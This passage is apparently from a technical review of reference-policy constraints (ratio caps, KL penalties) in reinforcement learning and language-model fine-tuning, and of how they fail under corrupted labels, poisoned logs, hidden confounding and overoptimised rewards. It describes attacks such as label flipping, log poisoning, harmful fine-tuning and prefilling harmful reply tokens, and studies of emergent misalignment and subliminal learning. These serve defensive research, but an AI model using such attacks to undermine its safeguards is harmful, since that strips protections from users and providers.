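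In training on human preferences, the attacker can flip which of two responses a person preferred. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, consider an agent that tries to improve the average of its worst outcomes, for example its worst 5%. It compares one attempt per round with a fixed reference attempt, and the attacker may flip up to $C$ labels over $K$ rounds. For a worst share $\alpha$ and $d$ features, the total loss compared with the best policy is of order

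$$\frac{d}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{K}{\alpha}} + \frac{dC}{\kappa\,\alpha}$$

apart from logarithmic factors and smaller terms. Here $\kappa$ measures how strongly people's choices respond to differences in reward.

Focusing on the worst 5% of outcomes instead of the overall average multiplies the loss from each flipped label by 20, but the loss from ordinary noise by only about 4.5, because an attacker can concentrate the errors on the outcomes that count most. If the attacker can flip a constant share of the labels, the loss per round never shrinks to zero, however long training continues.

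Ni and Lai's algorithm gives less weight to comparisons where its estimates are still uncertain, because false labels do the most damage there. In simulations with four kinds of attack, this weighting consistently reduced the total loss compared with a robust method that weighted all comparisons equally. But the algorithm must be given an upper limit on the number of flipped labels, and that number cannot be determined from the labels alone.

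### False calibration losses

Conformal policy control chooses its ratio cap using recorded losses, not the reward, so false losses can loosen the cap but false rewards alone can't. Prinster and colleagues prove their guarantee for losses that the system observes correctly.

In the earlier news-site example, 9 of the common headline's 900 viewers complained, as did 10 of the rare headline's 100 viewers. The optimised policy shows each headline half the time. Suppose the site accepts complaints on up to 2% of visits. With honest records, the search stops almost immediately, and the rare headline stays at 10% of visits. If eight of the complaints about the rare headline are missing, the left-hand side of the conformal condition becomes

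$$\frac{10 + 20p}{1{,}000 + 10p}$$

where $p$ is the probability of showing the rare headline. At $p = 0.5$ this is 1.99%, so the optimised policy passes without any restriction. Its true complaint rate is 5.5%, nearly three times the tolerance. Fewer than 1% of the records were wrong, and a broken complaint form could have caused the error as easily as an attacker.

False complaints instead keep the site at its safe policy, so an attacker who can only add complaints can block improvements but can't cause harm this way.

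The search tries only the cap values that the operator lists in advance. If every listed value keeps the final ratio at or below 2, the learned policy's true complaint rate can be at most twice the safe policy's, even when the logs contain false losses. This guarantee comes from the fixed ceiling, because an attacker can influence any further protection that the calibration adds.

### Hidden confounding

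Even when every entry in the log is accurate, the recorded probabilities can mislead if the old decision-maker acted on information that the log omits and that also affects the outcome. Such information is called a hidden confounder. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) gives the example of hormone replacement therapy. An observational study suggested that it reduced coronary heart disease by 40% to 50%. In a parallel randomised trial, the treated group had so much more heart disease that the trial had to stop early.

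Suppose half of all patients are frail, and doctors can see this but the log doesn't record it. Doctors give a drug to 20% of the frail patients and 80% of the others. The drug lowers the chance of recovery from 40% to 30% for frail patients and from 90% to 80% for the others. In the log, 70% of treated patients recovered, compared with 50% of untreated ones. The drug appears to help because doctors mostly gave it to patients who were likely to recover anyway.

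Reweighting cannot correct this bias. In the log, doctors treated half of all patients, so a policy that treats everyone has an importance ratio of 2 for every treated patient. There are no extreme weights to truncate, and more data only increases confidence in the wrong answer. Kallus and Zhou distinguish the nominal propensity, which is the probability of treatment given what the log records, from the true propensity, which also depends on how the patient would respond and cannot be estimated from the log.

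Hidden confounding can also invalidate the bound that a ratio cap provides. Suppose the drug causes a serious side effect in 10% of frail patients and in nobody else, and that 1% of all patients suffer it under the doctors. A policy that treats everyone satisfies a cap of 2 on the recorded ratio, so the bound appears to limit the side effect to 2% of patients. The true rate is 5%. Even a policy that treats every patient with the recorded probability of 50% raises the rate to 2.5%. The bound requires comparing the two policies' probabilities in the same situation, which includes the patient's frailty. For frail patients, treating everyone has a true ratio of 5, which exceeds the cap.

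This is mainly a danger when people made the logged decisions. A production ranker is software, so if the log records all its inputs, the recorded probabilities are the true ones.

Kallus and Zhou's remedy is to assume a limit on how much the hidden information can matter. The operator chooses a number $\Gamma$, and assumes that the odds of each treatment under the true propensity are within a factor of $\Gamma$ of the odds under the nominal one. For a nominal propensity of $\tilde e$, the true inverse weight then lies between

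$$1 + \frac{1}{\Gamma}\Big(\frac{1}{\tilde e} - 1\Big) \quad\text{and}\quad 1 + \Gamma\Big(\frac{1}{\tilde e} - 1\Big)$$

The algorithm compares each policy with a baseline policy, using the weights in this range that make the comparison least favorable to the policy, and chooses the policy that does best in this comparison.

In the example, a nominal propensity of 0.5 gives weights between $1 + 1/\Gamma$ and $1 + \Gamma$, or 1.4 to 3.5 when $\Gamma = 2.5$. The worst case gives the larger weight to treated patients who did not recover and to untreated patients who did. The estimated recovery rates become 48% with the drug and 71% without it, so the algorithm would keep the baseline of treating nobody. The drug's apparent benefit disappears once $\Gamma$ exceeds about 1.5.

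Kallus and Zhou prove that if $\Gamma$ is large enough, the learned policy is no worse than the baseline, apart from an error that shrinks as the amount of data grows. They tested the method on partly simulated data from the hormone therapy study and used the randomised trial to check the results. With realistic confounding, their policies could improve on the baseline, while methods that did not account for it did harm.

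Choosing $\Gamma$ is difficult because the data contain no information about it. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) tested Kallus and Zhou's method on simulated data with a known $\Gamma$. The method did well when confounding was weak, but it got worse quickly when $\Gamma$ was set above the true value. An operator who raises $\Gamma$ to be careful may therefore learn a much less useful policy.

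*Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) also maximizes the worst-case gain over a given baseline:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \inf_{Q}\; \mathbb{E}_Q\big[Y(\pi(X)) - Y(\pi_0(X))\big]$$

Here $X$ is what the log records about a patient, $Y(a)$ is the outcome under treatment $a$, and $Q$ ranges over every explanation of the data that the assumed limit allows. Where the new policy chooses the same treatment as the baseline, the difference is zero under every $Q$. Only departures from the baseline carry any risk, so there is good reason to stay close to it when the evidence is weak. But the baseline here is a rule that uses only recorded information, such as treating nobody. The doctors also used information that wasn't recorded, so a system that sees only the log can't copy their decisions.

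### Different probabilities for the same text

In language-model training, the recorded probabilities can be slightly wrong because one program generates the text and another trains the model on it. These errors can compound over a long response. If each token's recorded probability is 0.1% too high, the recorded probability of a 1,000-token response is too high by a factor of $1.001^{1000}$, or about 2.7. In general, if the record overstates the reference's probabilities by a factor of up to $c$, a cap of $\beta$ on the ratio computed from the record permits a true ratio of up to $c\beta$. A cap of 2 could therefore allow this response to become 5.4 times as likely as it was under the reference.

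Storing the probabilities that the generating program used is more accurate than recomputing them later, and Qi and colleagues estimate that it reduces training costs by about 25%. In their tests, truncating large ratios instead made training collapse sooner, perhaps because it systematically reduced the influence of rare tokens. To enforce a cap on a deployed model, an operator needs the probabilities from the program that serves users.

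### A reference estimated from a poisoned log

A cap protects users only if an attacker cannot change the reference policy. Suppose the production system takes a harmful action once in a million times, and an attacker adds false entries until the action makes up about 1% of the log. A reference policy estimated from this log also takes the action about 1% of the time. With a cap of 2, the learned policy can take it about 2% of the time, 20,000 times the production system's rate, and still satisfy the cap.

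Other methods from earlier sections fail in the same way. SPIBB copies the reference wherever an action has too few entries. If the threshold is 200, an attacker can lift this restriction on an action by adding 200 false entries. PRPO's claim to be safe regardless of user behavior covers clicks, but not the record of which rankings users saw. Gupta and colleagues estimate each document's weight under the production ranker by averaging over the logged rankings. Those rankings were accurate in the adversarial-click experiment, but false ones would have moved the point from which PRPO measures its limits.

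*Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) shows that training on a corrupted log can make a policy heavy-tailed, so that it gives some probability to actions far from its usual ones, including bad actions. The policies in the study controlled simulated robots and were kept frozen after this training while a second policy learned from new experience. A training method designed to resist corruption made the frozen policies more heavy-tailed, although it improved the estimated values.

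Ordinary testing can miss this problem because, as He et al. point out, engineers usually evaluate such a policy by always taking its most probable action, which hides the others. If that policy then becomes the reference, a ratio cap still allows the bad actions, at up to a multiple of their probability under the reference. He et al. reduced the problem by giving less weight to low-value actions that the frozen policy rarely takes, which improved performance by about 13.6%. But this correction relies on value estimates from the same corrupted data.

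It is much safer to keep the production system itself and compute its probabilities directly. This works for a ranker or other software that engineers already trust. It does not help when the reference must be learned from examples, as with a language model trained to imitate people, because harmful examples then become part of the reference.

### Situations the log does not cover

An accurate log can still cover a different mix of situations from the one the new policy will face. A ratio cap holds separately in each situation, so even when the mix changes, the new policy causes at most $\beta$ times the harm that the reference would cause in the new mix. But the reference may cause more harm in the new mix than it did in the log. If complaints under the news site's old policy rise from 1% to 4% on election day, a cap of 1.2 permits 4.8%.

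Conformal policy control sets an absolute tolerance, so it is more exposed to such changes. Prinster and colleagues suggest monitoring for shifts in the mix of situations, and write that when one occurs, the operator may need to recalibrate or accept some excess risk. Recalibration requires new loss records, which the operator can collect only after some users have met the new conditions.

Attackers can also choose the situations a policy faces. Someone who wants harmful output from a language model can search for prompts to which the reference model already responds harmfully. Keeping the new model close to the reference does not help with those prompts, because even a perfect copy would give the same harmful responses.

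## What a penalty toward a safe language model prevents and costs

Many companies let customers fine-tune a language model on their own data. The company's reference policy is a model it trusts and has trained to refuse harmful requests. But the company can't reliably spot harmful examples in the data customers upload, and a small set of bad examples on one subject can also make a model give harmful answers on others. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models to write code with hidden security flaws, and the models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. An obvious defence is to penalise the fine-tuned model for moving away from the original.

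### Emergent misalignment

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested this penalty and four other defences on Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. They trained each model on 5,400 examples from one of four datasets, which contained code with hidden flaws or subtly harmful legal, medical or security advice. With the penalty, training minimises

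$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{data}} + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}$$

where the first term measures how badly the model predicts the examples. The KL divergence compares the model with the original on those same examples.

The team then asked each model eight open-ended questions, in three formats each, that were unrelated to the training data. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers, and an answer counted as misaligned if it was coherent but scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment. They also asked 30 new questions on the subject of the training data. These are the percentages of misaligned answers for the smaller model, with $\lambda = 0.1$:

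| Training data | General questions, no defence | General questions, KL penalty | Trained subject, no defence | Trained subject, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 51.6 | 25.7 |
| Legal | 25.3 | 2.2 | 22.7 | 8.7 |
| Medical | 19.8 | 1.6 | 51.7 | 35.8 |
| Security | 26.3 | 2.0 | 16.8 | 6.6 |

The penalty removed at least nine tenths of the broad misalignment in every case. Harmful advice affected the larger model more, making 35% to 41% of its general answers misaligned. The penalty reduced this to between 2.5% and 5.8%.

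Two of the other defences did slightly better on the smaller model. One adds a direction associated with "evil" behavior to the network's internal activations during training, so that the model learns less of that behavior itself. It cut broad misalignment by 97% on average. The other mixes in ordinary helpful examples, chosen because misaligned models predict them much worse than the aligned model does. Adding 5% of such examples cut broad misalignment by 94%. Using a system prompt during training that described the model as malicious helped less, and a penalty on changes in the activations had almost no effect.

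Kaczér and colleagues count the drop in the last column as a cost, because a provider wants customers to be able to teach a model unusual behavior. A patient would probably disagree, since the penalised model still gave misaligned answers to more than a third of the medical questions. The two effects depend differently on the penalty weight, as the results for the medical data show:

| Penalty weight | Misaligned, general questions (%) | Misaligned, medical questions (%) |
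|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.8 | 51.7 |
| 0.01 | 15.4 | 53.4 |
| 0.03 | 10.3 | 52.5 |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 35.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.0 | 6.6 |
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

A penalty weight of 0.03 halved the broad misalignment without reducing what the model learned about medicine, so the penalty does more than slow learning. Changing the learning rate over time doesn't seem to have the same effect. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several learning-rate schedules when training on risky financial advice, and none gave a clearly better-aligned model at the same training loss.

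The protection may not last, however. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, found that the misalignment becomes general again after very little training without the penalty, as Kaczér and colleagues report. Soligo and colleagues attribute this to general misalignment being easier to reach than narrow misalignment, because it takes a smaller change in the parameters and is more stable. A provider would therefore have to apply the penalty in every later round of fine-tuning, which is impossible once it has released the weights.

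### What the penalty stops a model from learning

To measure how much the penalty hinders learning from harmless data, Kaczér and colleagues invented an arithmetic task in which the operators change meaning. In one version, plus and times swap places, so 4 + 2 equals 8. Ordinary fine-tuning on 9,000 examples raised the smaller model's accuracy on the three altered versions from at most 1% to between 30% and 38%. With the KL penalty, accuracy stayed at 0%, 1% and 0%. The model still learned the task with each of the other four defences.

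A model can still learn to do new things under the penalty. The same model initially answered no questions correctly on a reading test in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. Fine-tuning raised its score to 41.6% without the penalty and 44.6% with it. Faroese probably differs from the plus sign task because the penalty is largest where the model has to abandon a confident prediction. The original model is confident about what a plus sign means, but it has less to unlearn in the Faroese test, where the answers are passages from the text it is given. The small gain from adding the penalty comes from a single run, but moderate limits also slightly improved performance under conformal policy control.

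A penalty can also limit how much a model improves through reinforcement learning. Kaczér and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on school mathematics with GRPO and tested it on 100 new problems, averaging over three runs. Without a penalty, accuracy rose from 66% to 91%. With penalty weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 1, it ended at 88%, 78% and 61%, so the strongest penalty left the model worse than before training.

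### Limiting only what matters for safety

A penalty computed on all the customer's data restrains harmless changes as much as harmful ones. *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead computes the KL divergence on 100 safety examples, mostly harmful requests with safe replies. The model can then freely change how it does arithmetic, as long as it responds to harmful requests as before.

They also change the training step when the two aims conflict. Let $g$ be the gradient of the customer's training loss and $a$ the gradient of the KL divergence on the safety examples. If $g \cdot a$ is negative, a step that helps the customer's task would make the model less safe. The method then replaces $g$ with

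$$g' = g - \frac{g \cdot a}{\|a\|^2}\, a$$

which is perpendicular to $a$, and moves the parameters against $g' + \rho a$ for some positive $\rho$. Because $g' \cdot a = 0$, a small enough step always reduces the divergence on the current safety examples.

Yi and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples of a sentiment-classification task, with some harmful examples mixed in. As the harmful share rose from 5% to 25%, the rate of unsafe responses to harmful requests rose from 35% to 54% with ordinary fine-tuning. Adding safety examples to the training data, without SafeGrad's penalty or altered gradient, kept the rate at 3% for the smallest harmful share, but the rate reached 38% for the largest. SafeGrad kept it between 3% and 4.4%, and average accuracy on the customer's task fell only from 94.3% to 93.7%. These figures reflect the combined effect of the penalty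 and the altered gradient. The safety examples and the test requests came from versions of the same dataset, so the experiment provides little evidence about harms that the safety examples don't resemble.

Another approach restricts changes to the model's predictions more for some tokens than for others. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) argues that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply, which determine whether the model refuses. After six gradient steps of fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the share of harmful requests that Llama-2-7B-Chat answered harmfully rose from 1.5% to 88%. The fine-tuned model differed from the original most in those first tokens.

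The paper's remedy weakens the training signal for a token as its probability rises above the aligned model's. If $w$ is the ratio of the new probability to the aligned model's, the method multiplies the token's ordinary gradient by

$$\frac{2}{1 + w^{\beta_t}}$$

where $\beta_t$ sets the strength of the limit at position $t$. It is 2 for the second to fifth tokens and 0.1 after that. Once a token has become ten times as likely, its gradient falls to 2% of normal in the protected positions but only to 89% later in the reply. The first token gets an intermediate strength of 0.5. Like PPO's clipping, this removes an incentive and doesn't cap the ratio.

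These are the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat, where the task score is a measure of text overlap for the first two harmless tasks and accuracy for the third:

| Fine-tuning data | Harmful replies, ordinary (%) | Harmful replies, limited (%) | Task score, ordinary | Task score, limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9 | 4.6 | – | – |
| Examples teaching total obedience | 79.5 | 8.1 | – | – |
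| Dialogue summaries | 23.4 | 3.2 | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Database queries | 15.4 | 3.2 | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| School mathematics | 3.3 | 2.0 | 41.7 | 37.4 |

The limit lowers performance only slightly on the first two harmless tasks and by about four points on mathematics, where ordinary fine-tuning had done little harm. For a second model, Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, the mathematics score did not fall.

Staying close to the aligned model also preserves its weaknesses. When an attacker wrote the first five tokens of a harmful reply and let the original Llama model continue, the continuation was harmful 42% of the time. Protecting the model's first tokens can't prevent this, because the attacker has already written them. Further training on examples where the model starts a harmful reply and then refuses reduced the rate to 3%, but this training deliberately moves the model away from the reference. *ShallowDefend*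 (2026) still describes the safety alignment of current models as shallow. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) selects tokens by content instead of position, and constrains the 50 whose probabilities differ most between the safe model and its base model on harmful questions.

### A penalty that fades

A penalty can also vary over the course of training. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) use such a penalty against subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher model's traits from data that seem unrelated to them. For example, they told a teacher to love dragons and had it continue lists of random numbers. A student trained on the numbers it produced can become more likely to name the dragon as its favorite animal.

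The method holds the weight of a KL penalty toward the original student at 1 for the first of three passes over the data, then lowers it steadily to zero. Across five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, training on the teacher's numbers raised the probability that the student named the teacher's favorite animal by an average of 3.0 percentage points without the penalty and 0.2 with it. Training on the teacher's solutions to mathematics problems raised that probability by 3.3 points without the penalty and 0.9 with it. Mathematics scores rose by 23 points without the penalty and 22 with it, although one model's gain was 7 points smaller with the penalty.

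In further tests on three of the models, a penalty during the first pass worked better than the same penalty during the last. This seems to conflict with Soligo and colleagues' finding that misalignment returns soon after the penalty ends. The conflict may arise partly because Yanagisawa and colleagues average a trait over the whole of training, since it can rise and fall. A trait that came back near the end would raise that average only a little. A love of dragons may also behave differently from broad misalignment. Until someone tests a fading penalty on harmful data, a provider would be safer keeping the penalty on.

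### How true reward changes with distance

In reinforcement learning, the damage can come from the reward instead of the data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, is the classic measurement of this. They used a large reward model in place of human judgement, trained smaller reward models on its ratings, and optimised language models to score well on the smaller ones. As a language model moved away from its starting point, its score from the small reward model kept rising, but its score from the large one rose and then fell.

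Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. They fitted the change in true reward with

$$d\,(a - b\,d) \quad\text{and}\quad d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the size of the reward model. The first formula is for picking the best of several samples, and the second is for reinforcement learning. Under the first, true reward peaks at $d = a/2b$ and is back at its starting value when the KL divergence is four times as large as at the peak. Under the second, it takes about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. Adding a KL penalty during reinforcement learning did not measurably improve the true reward at a given distance. It acted much like stopping early.

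Later work suggested that distance from the reference policy is a less reliable guide than it had seemed. When reward errors are heavy-tailed, measured reward can grow without limit while the policy barely moves from the reference. In the Mixtral experiment, a budget of 20 nats was enough for the teacher to stop talking. The curve describes only one kind of faulty reward, so it can't give a safe distance for every task. It also doesn't show what happens when the reward is almost always right, which is the situation where the argument against a fixed reference starts.

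### The case for dropping the fixed reference

In mathematics and programming, a simple program can often check the answer, which leaves less for a model to exploit than a learned reward does. A model that learns to reason at length also has to write very differently from the initial model. *DAPO* (2025) therefore treats a penalty toward the initial model as unnecessary and omits it. Its training system raised a 32-billion-parameter model from near 0% to 50% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, compared with 30% for a basic version of GRPO.

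The paper adds its techniques one at a time, and the score rises from 30 to 36, 38, 41, 42 and finally 50. Removing the KL penalty isn't one of those steps, so the 20-point gain doesn't measure the penalty's effect on the score. One step, which loosened PPO's clipping by raising the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28, added two points.

NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* argues that dropping the penalty suits models that have had no supervised fine-tuning, while a model that already reasons well benefits from a very small penalty, with a weight of 0.0001. NVIDIA's method also resets the reference policy during long runs, as does a similar method, ProRL. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), training with a fixed reference stalls after a few hundred steps.

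With such resets, NVIDIA's 1.5-billion-parameter model improved by 14.7 percentage points in mathematics, 13.9 in coding, 25.1 in science and 54.8 on logic puzzles. Some of the gain on puzzles came from learning the required answer format. Each reset also restarted the optimiser, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from the new reference. After several resets, the penalty no longer measures distance from the model the developers originally trusted.

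More recent experiments directly measure how much the penalty reduces performance. In *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a penalty weight of 0.001 did not reduce the model's ability, but a weight of 0.1 lowered its score by more than five percentage points. *KairosVL* (2026), which trains a model to interpret time series, found that the penalty helped while the model learned to recognise patterns but hurt while it learned to reason about them.

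*Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) tests whether the penalty preserves what a model can already do. Penalty weights of 0.001 and 0.01 limited the gains in mathematics, and the model still lost more of its abilities than when it kept training on its own earlier successes. One reason is that a penalty toward the initial model can't protect skills the model acquires later. In coding, where the initial model could already solve nearly all the problems within 64 attempts, the stronger penalty preserved most of that ability but sharply limited further improvement. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to avoid this trade-off by preserving only the model's distribution over correct responses.

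Some evidence, however, suggests that a limit need not reduce performance as much as it first appears to. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) examined problems that a model fails to learn even when it sometimes finds the right answer. Removing the KL penalty or raising the clipping limit did not help the model learn them. In *Extreme Region Policy Distillation*, Chen, Wang and Yan (2026) trained a model for many steps on one fixed batch and found that a tighter KL limit only lowered its best performance. But when they used the trained model to teach the original model under a trust region, the new model performed as well or better with a much smaller divergence. Much of the first model's movement had therefore not improved its performance.

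The case for dropping the reference lacks evidence about safety. Neither DAPO nor NVIDIA's report includes a safety test. However, *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) concludes that training with automatically checked rewards can improve reasoning without weakening a model's safeguards, under assumptions it describes as plausible. This result is encouraging for mathematics, but it doesn't extend to rewards that are easier to exploit.

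Developers can also put safety into the reward. *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026) trains with the KL penalty switched off and uses a separate model to judge whether responses are safe. Protection then depends on that judge, since nothing in the objective limits harmful behavior the judge fails to recognise.

### The ceiling on improvement

A strict ratio cap has a cost that better training can't remove. If the reference policy takes some action 1% of the time and the cap is 5, the learned policy can take it at most 5% of the time, however good it is. The proof is the one that bounded harm, with a non-negative reward in place of the cost:

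$$V(\pi) \le \beta\, V(\pi_0)$$

If the cap lets a response become at most five times as likely as it was under the safe model, a problem that the safe model solves in 1% of its attempts can be solved in at most 5% after training. Solving it every time would require a cap of at least 100. Because the cap applies equally to good and harmful responses, that would also let a harmful response with a probability of one in a million rise to one in 10,000.

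A KL penalty has a softer ceiling. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the best policy under a penalty of weight $\lambda$ multiplies the odds of a right answer by $e^{1/\lambda}$. These are the highest success rates a cap of 5 allows and the ones that the best penalised policies reach:

| Success rate under the reference | Ratio cap of 5 | KL weight of 1 | KL weight of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
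| One in a million | 5 in a million | 2.7 in a million | 2.2% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.27% | 96% |
| 1% | 5% | 2.7% | 99.6% |
| 20% | 100% | 40% | almost 100% |

At a weight of 0.01 or below, the penalty puts practically no limit on what the policy can eventually learn. The drawbacks that *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* found at such weights probably arise because the penalty slows learning and training has a limited number of steps.

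A moving reference removes the ceiling, since the permitted steps add up over many updates.

If a program can check the answers, an operator can offset much of the ceiling's effect by letting the capped model try many times. A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts has a 96% chance of at least one success in 64 independent attempts, compared with 47% for the reference model, which succeeds on 1%. Repeated attempts are reasonable for a mathematics problem, where a wrong answer wastes only computing time. For an agent that sends emails or moves money, each attempt is another chance to do harm.
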